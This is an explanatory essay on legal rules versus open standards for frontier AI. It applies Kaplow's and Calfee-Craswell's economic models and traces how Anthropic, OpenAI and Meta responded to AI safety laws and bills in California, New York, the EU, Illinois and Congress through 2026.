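# Why regulated AI developers might prefer bright-line safety rules to open standards

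## What separates a bright-line rule from an open standard?

Governments can write a safety requirement in two basic ways. A bright-line rule fixes the content of the requirement in advance, so that anyone can check compliance against a stated fact or number. An open standard requires a quality of conduct, such as "reasonable care", and leaves a regulator or court to decide afterwards what that quality demanded. Lawmakers now face this choice for artificial intelligence, especially for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The form of the law affects what these companies spend on compliance, how well they can predict a penalty, and how much influence they have over the details. A developer might prefer bright-line rules for any of these reasons, though there are also reasons to prefer open standards.

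As of December 2026, frontier AI laws are in force in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024). The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act have been enacted and take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026, but its safety-framework and audit duties begin only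 in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois largely copied the other two states, and the law firm Crowell & Moring regards the three statutes together as "essentially a national framework" (*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

### When the law gets its content

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a bright-line rule, while a requirement to drive reasonably is an open standard. The limit makes 60 illegal and 54 legal, whatever the weather. Under the standard, driving at 60 might be fine on a dry morning and reckless in fog. The driver has to guess, and a judge or jury gives the binding answer after the trip.

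The best-known economic account of this difference comes from Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School. His *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) defines it by timing alone. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets its content afterwards. His *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives the example of water pollution. Under a rule, the government publishes a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply. Under a standard, it forbids the release of "hazardous substances", and which substances are hazardous is decided only when a case arises.

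Whether a law is a rule or a standard depends on more than the wording of the statute. Suppose a statute mentions only hazardous substances, but everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study of the dangers. Kaplow counts that law as essentially a rule, because firms can read the study before they act. Precedent has the same effect more slowly. Once a court has ruled on one kind of release and later courts will follow the ruling, that part of the standard has become a rule. A "reasonable care" requirement for AI developers would therefore be most open in its first years, before any court decisions or official guidance existed.

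This question of timing is separate from complexity, though people often confuse the two because they imagine rules as short and blunt and standards as sensitive to every circumstance. Kaplow points out that tax codes and many safety regulations are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if simply asked what tax or safety regime was appropriate. Courts applying a standard could in principle consider everything, but they usually consider rather little, because nobody commissions extensive expert studies for a modest lawsuit.

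A bright-line rule can be stricter or laxer than an open standard. A speed limit of 120 miles per hour is clear but very lax, while a court applying "drive reasonably" might expect 20 in thick fog. A request for a bright-line rule is therefore not enough to tell whether a developer wants a weaker law or the same law with its content settled earlier.

### What each form costs

Setting a law's content in advance means paying to work it out in advance. A government that wants to list hazardous substances must first study them and choose safe thresholds. A government that only forbids hazardous releases can skip the studies, but then every firm, and every court that hears a dispute, must decide for itself what is hazardous. Kaplow compares the one-time cost of the first approach with the costs of the second, which recur with each act.

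Let F be the cost of writing the law, n the number of acts it governs, c the actor's cost per act of finding out what the law requires, p the chance that an act leads to a dispute, and a the cost of deciding that dispute (the notation is not Kaplow's). The total cost is then F + n(c + pa). A rule has a higher F than a standard but lower values of c and a. The figures below are invented. They describe a law on releases of AI models, one in five of which leads to a dispute.

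| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law, once | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Finding out what it requires, per release | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Deciding one dispute | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected cost per release (c + pa) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Total after 4 releases | $2,080,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total after 10 releases | $2,200,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Total after 50 releases | $3,000,000 | $10,200,000 |

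With these numbers, a rule and a standard cost the same at ten releases, and the rule is cheaper beyond that. Kaplow's example is dry cleaning. Thousands of small shops dispose of the same fluids, and few of them could work out the environmental effects alone, so it makes sense for the government to specify the permitted methods. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the studies needed to write a rule may never be worth their cost.

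The case for a rule depends on how often the regulated act occurs, not on how many developers there are. Schuett and colleagues note that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any time, which suggests that a standard would suit frontier AI. But a single developer might report incidents, update models and make security decisions many times a year, which makes those acts good candidates for rules. Deciding whether a capability that no model had before is tolerable is much closer to the kind of rare decision that suits a standard.

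Rules also cost more when they go out of date. If the rule in the table had to be replaced after every five releases, the government would spend the $2,000,000 again each time, and the rule would never become cheaper than the standard. Kaplow accepts that a rule is worth less if it is expected to need revision, but doesn't think this makes it worthless. Agencies do revise detailed regulations, and standards also become harder to predict when a field is changing.

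Rules also have a benefit that the table leaves out. Kaplow argues that more people comply when they can easily learn what the law requires. Fewer give up harmless activities out of caution, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones in the mistaken belief that they will escape a penalty. But this argument assumes that the rule and the standard have the same content. If nobody yet knows what makes a frontier model safe, the rule may require the wrong things, and developers will then easily and accurately comply with those requirements.

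### From abstract to specific

Most real requirements lie somewhere between the two forms. A statute that forbids hazardous releases and adds a partial list, or some criteria, has settled part of its content in advance. Schuett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, drew the resulting spectrum for frontier AI. (They write "principle" where this text has "open standard".) Their treatment of model evaluation, the testing of a model for dangerous capabilities, shows how one duty can move along it:

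- At the abstract end, developers must use adequate methods for empirically testing their systems.
- A more specific version names evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and sets out the purpose and outline of the testing: which kinds of capability to examine, for example, or that independent third parties take part.
- At the specific end, the law prescribes a detailed testing regime.

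A single regime can make some requirements more specific than others. Schuett and colleagues would make duties to report information quite specific, because governments have a fairly clear idea of what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. They would make security controls moderately specific and leave evaluation requirements abstract for now, since they judged evaluation in 2024 to be "more art than science". Requirements can also become more or less specific over time. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted toward broader ones from the 1990s, after the detailed rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

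Different bodies can also supply the details. A legislature may pass an abstract duty, a regulator may issue more specific regulations under it, and a standards body may then write a technical standard, a detailed specification that despite its name usually works as a set of rules. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but in the EU a company that follows one from an officially appointed body gets what Schuett and colleagues describe as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it has complied with the law itself. A duty that is open-ended in the statute may therefore be close to a checklist by the time engineers apply it.

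Where no such details exist, the developer is the first to supply them. Schuett and colleagues emphasize this stage, when the company interprets the principle and decides how best to comply, whereas Kaplow's definition emphasizes the adjudicator who comes later. The two accounts are compatible, since the developer acts on a working guess that someone with more authority may eventually reject.

Scholars also classify regulations by what they require. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese asks whether a regulation specifies means or ends, and whether it targets one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Three of the resulting types recur in AI law.

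A prescriptive requirement mandates a particular action, which puts it at the rule end of the spectrum between rules and standards. Coglianese's examples include installing a hazard warning sign with a certain color scheme. An AI equivalent might be encrypting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior.

A performance requirement orders a result and leaves the method to the firm. It can be a rule or a standard, depending on how the lawmaker describes the result. "Safeguards must block 99.9% of the attempts in this test set" is a rule by Kaplow's definition, since the developer can check it before release, while "safeguards must be effective" is an open standard. A performance requirement can also differ little from one that prescribes a method. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University cites a court's observation that requiring a driver to be able to see in the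 dark is not very different from requiring the car to have lights, but adds that the difference can grow as technology offers other ways of seeing.

A management requirement orders the firm to have a plan for controlling its risks and to follow it. It falls between a rule and a standard, because whether a plan exists is a yes-or-no question but whether it is good enough usually is not. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, found that the approach can work when firms differ from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring the results, conditions that fairly describe frontier AI. They also warn that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous. Schuett and colleagues group performance and management requirements with principles because they are less specific than rules, but acknowledge that some scholars see real differences among them. The classification is more mixed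 under Kaplow's timing test, because a numerical target or a deadline for filing a plan fixes content in advance.

### Three choices inside one law

An AI law's drafters have to choose between a rule and a standard at least three times: when they decide whom the law covers, what those companies must do, and when the state may penalize or stop them. Arguments about whether the whole law is a rule or a standard tend to overlook this. The Illinois act shows how these choices can differ within one law.

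Illinois used a bright-line rule to decide which AI developers bear its law's heaviest duties. Those duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual gross revenue exceeds $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). An accountant can apply that threshold. The legislature could instead have borrowed the definition in Schuett and colleagues, who define frontier systems as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company near the edge might then not know whether the law applied to it until a regulator decided.

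Illinois's AI safety act regulates conduct through both rules and standards. A developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish a report that includes the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and a means of contact, according to the law firm Clark Hill. This is a prescriptive rule. Large developers must also disclose how they plan to mitigate potentially "catastrophic risks", as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, which is a management requirement that leaves far more room for judgment. The act also requires an annual audit of compliance by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as its main step beyond California and New York. The audit's timetable is a rule, but where the duty being audited is open-ended, the auditor will have to decide part of what it requires.

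Only the state attorney general can enforce Illinois's frontier AI law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximums are fixed, but the penalty within them is a matter of judgment. Other laws could let the state intervene before any harm occurs, for example through licenses or safety cases, which Schuett and colleagues mention. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A power to stop any release that lacked a required report would be a rule, while a power to stop releases that posed an "unreasonable risk" would be a standard, even if every other clause in the statute were a bright-line rule.

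Liability is legal responsibility for a violation or a harm, and it usually means having to pay. Its two main forms are penalties and lawsuits by injured people seeking compensation. Legislators amended the Illinois bill to make clear that it does not give private citizens a right to sue, the Daily Herald reported.

Negligence is a common ground for such suits. The injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Kaplow describes negligence as all-or-nothing, since slightly more care can spare a defendant from paying very large damages. Negligence is based on the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. This duty is the classic open standard, and a legislature can also write it into a statute so that a regulator can enforce it before anyone is injured.

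A safe harbor provision protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Legislators can attach one to a duty of care, so that a developer owes reasonable care but escapes liability if it has passed a named test. The developer then gets much of the predictability of a rule, and the public's protection depends heavily on the quality of the test.

That gives firms a reason to care who writes the test. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Schuett and colleagues describe how this can happen when companies that want to cut their costs and uncertainty dominate the standards body that fills in the details. It can also happen under open standards, because a firm can argue its case to the officials who apply them, one decision at a time.

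## Which rules have AI developers asked for?

Frontier developers have asked for bright-line rules in some areas but not others. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose positions make up most of the public record, have generally accepted numerical coverage thresholds and pressed for tight limits on officials' power over developers. They have mostly resisted fixed rules on how to make a model safe. The two companies have disagreed about liability, and OpenAI has changed its position on it.

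### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024. The bill used a bright-line threshold, based on computing power and training cost, to determine which models it covered, but its main duty was an open standard. Early versions required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. A later version required reasonable care to avoid that risk. Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol with some specific contents, including tests that outsiders could replicate and the conditions for a full shutdown.

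The bill would have given officials a lot of discretion. Under the version before the legislature that summer, the state attorney general could have sued over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would also have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027.

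Anthropic objected in a July 2024 letter to the legislature and asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under its proposal, the state would drop most of the advance requirements, abandon the planned division, and hold a developer responsible if its model caused a catastrophe. The quality of the safety protocol would then count for or against the developer. Anthropic argued that the catastrophes were still hypothetical and that the industry was still working out how best to prevent them.

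Anthropic's plan was close to the opposite of a request for bright-line rules. Under it, a developer would have learned whether its precautions were good enough only after a disaster, probably from a court. The company was apparently willing to accept that uncertainty to keep officials from choosing its safety measures. The threat of damages would also have been weakest for the worst disasters, because a developer worth $5 billion could pay for a $1 billion catastrophe but not for a $400 billion one.

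Legislators adopted several of Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 in August 2024, and the company then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that the bill would limit innovation and that the federal government should handle the matter, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Neither argument is an objection to open standards as such. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later reproduced a passage in which he agreed that safety protocols were needed but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

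Wiener's next bill, SB 53, is now in force in California. It kept a numerical threshold of 10^26 computing operations but replaced the general duty of care with disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models before deploying them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The duty to publish and the 15-day deadline are rules. Each company largely decides what to promise in its framework, but the state can seek penalties if the company breaks those promises. A developer can therefore commit itself to a bright-line rule, such as running a named test before every release, or to an open standard, such as "appropriate testing."

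Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued that laws written too early risked creating "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers. This is a fairly good argument against bright-line rules on safety measures when nobody yet knows which measures work. But Anthropic also asked for SB 53 to require more detail about developers' tests and to let regulators update the rules as the technology changed.

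In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked Governor Newsom to let developers satisfy California law by following federal or international safety frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical essay, described this as a request for a safe harbor and an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", meaning a search for the most convenient regulator. The request would have reduced the number of regimes OpenAI had to satisfy, whether they used rules or standards.

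### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill combined a numerical threshold for coverage with an open-ended ban on deploying any model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Anthropic complained that some key definitions were "overly broad/unclear", which made it hard to know how to comply. It also worried that the state might act against a company without first giving it a chance to fix a deficient safety plan.

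This is the closest thing in the state debates to a plain request for clearer law. Anthropic wanted New York to clarify which companies and incidents the act covered and how it would be enforced, but did not ask the state to specify the safety measures.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployments and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI now cite the amended act with approval. Because the amendments made the law both clearer and weaker, the companies' approval doesn't show which change they valued.

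The European Union offered developers more detailed guidance, and one of them turned it down. The AI Act places abstract duties on providers of models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties. The code's safety chapter sets out the steps of a risk-management process but lets each provider set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

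Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act, which is a complaint about strictness as well as clarity. Refusing did little to make Meta's own position more certain, because the company was still subject to the act's abstract duties and now had to find its own way of showing that it met them. Signing would have been the more obvious choice if Meta had wanted predictability above all.

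### Illinois

OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harms "intentionally or recklessly". A developer could also have met the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked California for a similar option.

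The bill covered any model that used more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Coverage was therefore a bright-line rule, and the duty to publish mostly was too. A court has to judge recklessness afterwards, but recklessness is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness because it usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. The shield applied only to the largest disasters, so a developer that had published its documents could still face an ordinary negligence suit if its carelessness seriously injured 50 people, but not if it seriously injured 500.

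OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported that Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf and warned against a "patchwork" of state requirements.

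Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement for *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Two law professors also criticized it in interviews with Munis. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's liability for harm from highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on its state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

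Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan and created a system for reporting incidents. The two companies asked the same legislature for opposite things on liability, since SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

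Neither bill became law. SB 3261 went to a Senate panel on AI and social media in February. The Illinois General Assembly's last recorded action on SB 3444 is its return to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Eleven days later OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which states that liability frameworks "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". That is hard to reconcile with the company's support for SB 3444, although the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection.

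The legislature instead passed SB 315, which became the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act and has no liability shield like SB 3444's. Amodei includes it among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. OpenAI also welcomed it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named independent audits as one of three elements that other states should copy. He warned those states against "policy creep" and highly technical reviews that he thought federal experts would handle better.

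### What the companies want from Congress

OpenAI's June blueprint would set bright-line limits on the government's power over releases but hold developers to an open standard. Once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could deploy without penalty. The developer would have to implement "appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risks are "appropriately managed". OpenAI also wanted federal law to preempt, or displace, state rules on the same frontier risks.

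Anthropic published its own proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, about a week later (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria every year. Developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and report critical incidents within 15 days. Both duties are easy to check. Other duties call for judgment. For example, the public version of a risk report should let readers reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the company's information.

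The framework goes further than OpenAI's on state power, because it accepts that there should be some way to block or deter dangerous deployments. It gives policymakers several options for limiting that power. Under one, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only on four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
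- The independent evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

Only the first of these is close to a bright-line rule. The last leaves the hardest judgment open, but the developer and the evaluator make it instead of the agency. Under another option, the agency would have to ask a court for any remedy.

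Anthropic did not ask for a liability shield in return. Under its framework, complying with federal law would not by itself create a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. The company also urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal replacement (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

On June 12, two days after that Reuters report, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, and access returned on July 1. The company responded that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation process.

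No federal law had set a safety test that Anthropic could have run beforehand to learn whether its models would be allowed. The order therefore gave every frontier developer a practical reason to fear official discretion. OpenAI's Lehane wrote a month later that an "undefined federal process" would not produce a coherent safety regime. The order may have strengthened Anthropic's wish to limit the agency's discretion, but it can't have been the original reason, since the framework came out before it.

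### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption of state AI laws, and the announcement that Mythos could carry out cyberattacks persuaded Trahan to join him, according to the research group LawAI. OpenAI called the two representatives' work a productive step with many provisions "worthy of support". The bill was still before Congress in late October.

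Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have considered a more open-ended law. It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. Coverage would depend on having "the most advanced capabilities", a less precise test than a compute threshold. The senators had published no text by mid-September. They later came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), which relayed a Punchbowl report.

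By then Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. The model would stay available unless the government won an order, whereas in the Senate version the government could block the model first and the company would then have to sue.

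Anthropic's test uses numbers to define how large the feared harm must be, but not how probable or how soon, so it isn't a bright-line rule. Two experts could agree that a model might help someone kill 1,000 people and still disagree about whether that risk was "imminent". The test is narrow but not especially precise, and a developer worried about losing a model might care more about the narrowness.

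Hashim (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. Judges would therefore form their own view of the technical evidence. They would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require them to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

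Other critics focused on the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act provides for standards or licensing for them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and would never let Commerce set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that preempts many state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. Hashim did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on company security.

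An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" that represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That is only partly right. The framework offered court enforcement as an option, but it also recommended published standards for evaluators, suggested that the government might license evaluators or assign them at random, and allowed for agency rulemaking. Its trigger for action was a "significant" risk, and the harm did not have to be imminent.

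Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone. The events of June make his explanation plausible, but it is still a guess about motive.

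### The rules companies set for themselves

Voluntary policies show what developers choose when they write and enforce the rules themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with fairly firm commitments and then moved toward relying on judgment.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded models by risk and allowed the company to deploy only those graded "medium" or below after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a highly capable model. Company leaders decide what is sufficient after an internal group advises them. This version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

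Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities advanced faster than it could put the required protections in place. The thresholds were hard to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter protections as a precaution because it could not determine whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. In the policy's third version, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It introduced regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

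Competition probably explains part of this. A company that binds itself to a strict rule may have to stop while its rivals continue, and Anthropic warned in its endorsement of SB 53 that competitive pressure could lead laboratories to cut back their safety programs. A law that applied the same strict rule to everyone would remove much of that disadvantage. The voluntary policies are therefore weak evidence about which laws the companies would accept, but better evidence that the companies found it difficult to write fixed safety thresholds they were willing to keep.

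### Does one pattern fit?

A tempting summary is that developers want precise limits on coverage, liability and state power, along with discretion over their safety measures. The companies' main requests fit only part of this:

| Request | Who decides whether safety measures are adequate | What the state or courts could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on SB 1047, July 2024 | The developer, then a court after a catastrophe | Impose liability after harm |
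| OpenAI on SB 3444, April 2026 | The developer | Impose liability for critical harm mainly if it was intentional or reckless |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | The developer, with advice from CAISI | Evaluate by a deadline, but not block |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The developer and an independent evaluator | Under one option, act on four listed violations |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The developer and a self-certified evaluator, then a court | Block a model if Commerce proves an imminent risk |

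AI developers' requests best fit a preference for discretion over safety measures, since none would have the government prescribe how to make a model safe. Numerical coverage thresholds also recur in the requests, but they are weak evidence of what developers prefer, because legislators with very different views have used them too.

OpenAI and Anthropic have more consistently asked for state power to be narrow than for it to be precisely defined. OpenAI's evaluation deadline is precise, but Anthropic's imminence test is not, nor was its 2024 proposal to leave the matter to liability. Under all these proposals, no agency could stop a model on its own judgment alone. Both companies have been more willing to accept open-ended judgments from evaluators or courts.

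Developers' positions on liability fit the pattern least well. OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, matches it, but OpenAI's blueprint contradicted that support two months later. Anthropic asked for liability instead of enforcement before harm occurs in 2024, opposed the Illinois bill, and rejected a federal safe harbor in June 2026. Meta's refusal to sign the EU code is another exception, because the code offered discretion over safety measures and a clearer route to compliance. Anthropic has also taken both sides on whether regulators should be able to update the rules. It asked for regulators to have that power when it endorsed SB 53, but thirteen months later it was circulating a bill that would deny the Commerce Department any power to set safety standards.

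## How does legal uncertainty change a developer's choices?

American frontier developers have to guess how much care a court will demand of them. They already owe a duty of care to anyone their models might foreseeably hurt (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024), but in 2024 there was little if any case law on general-purpose models. Courts in different states might disagree about whether a developer should have foreseen a criminal's misuse of its model, just as they have disagreed about gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. Congress could also change the law. In October 2026 Representative Trahan proposed a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

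### A model of a firm that has to guess

The best-known model of this problem is in Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper. In the model, a firm chooses a level of risk, x. For example, a railroad can save money by buying fewer spark arresters, which raises the risk that its sparks will set fire to neighboring fields. For an AI developer, a higher x might mean releasing a more dangerous model or spending less on safeguards.

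A firm that takes risk x gains B(x) and imposes expected harm L(x) on other people. Each extra unit of risk adds less to the firm's gain and more to the harm than the last. The best level of risk for society, x*, maximizes B(x) − L(x). At that level, one more unit of risk would add as much to the expected harm as to the firm's gain, so B'(x*) = L'(x*).

The law has a limit, z. A firm at or below the limit pays nothing, and a firm above it pays for all the harm, L(x). Under a bright-line rule the firm knows z. Under an open standard it finds out only after choosing x. Let F(x) be the probability that the limit turns out to be lower than x, which is also the chance that a court will hold the firm liable. The firm's expected profit is then:

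P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

The gain from taking slightly more risk is the derivative, B'(x) − F(x)L'(x) − F'(x)L(x). At x*, L' can replace B', which leaves:

[1 − F(x*)]L'(x*) − F'(x*)L(x*)

The firm takes more risk than x* if this is positive and less if it is negative. The first term is the extra harm from one more unit of risk, multiplied by the chance that the firm won't have to pay, and it pushes the firm toward risk. The second term is the increase in the chance of liability, multiplied by the full amount the firm would owe. This term pushes the firm toward caution, because a small reduction in risk might mean it pays nothing.

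The second term exists only because liability is all-or-nothing. If a firm that exceeded the limit paid only for the harm caused by the excess, a slight violation would cost it almost nothing. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty would then always lead to too little caution.

### A worked example

Let B(x) = 20x − x² and L(x) = x², in millions of dollars. Then x* is 5, where the firm gains 75 and the expected harm to others is 25. The table compares three known limits with two uncertain ones, each equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

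| Legal limit | Risk the firm picks | Expected harm | Expected damages paid | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Uncertain: 4 to 6 | 4.4 | 19.2 | 3.6 | 64.8 |
| Uncertain: 1 to 9 | 5.3 | 28.4 | 15.4 | 62.8 |
| Known: 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.3 | 0 | 57.8 |
| Known: 8 | 8 | 64 | 0 | 96 |

Uncertainty hurts the firm in both cases, but the public gets more caution in one and less in the other. At x = 5, the firm has a 50% chance of liability under either uncertain standard, so the first term is 0.5 × 10, or 5. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, depends on the width of the range. When the range is 4 to 6, each unit of risk raises the chance of liability by 50 percentage points, so the second term is 0.5 × 25, or 12.5. The total is −7.5, and the firm cuts its risk. When the range is 1 to 9, each unit adds only 12.5 percentage points, so the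 second term is about 3.1. The total is about 1.9, and the firm takes more risk.

Uncertainty also hurts the firm far more than society as a whole. The firm loses 10 to 12, while the net gain to everyone, B(x) − L(x), falls by at most 0.8 from 50. Under the wide range, most of the firm's loss goes to victims as compensation.

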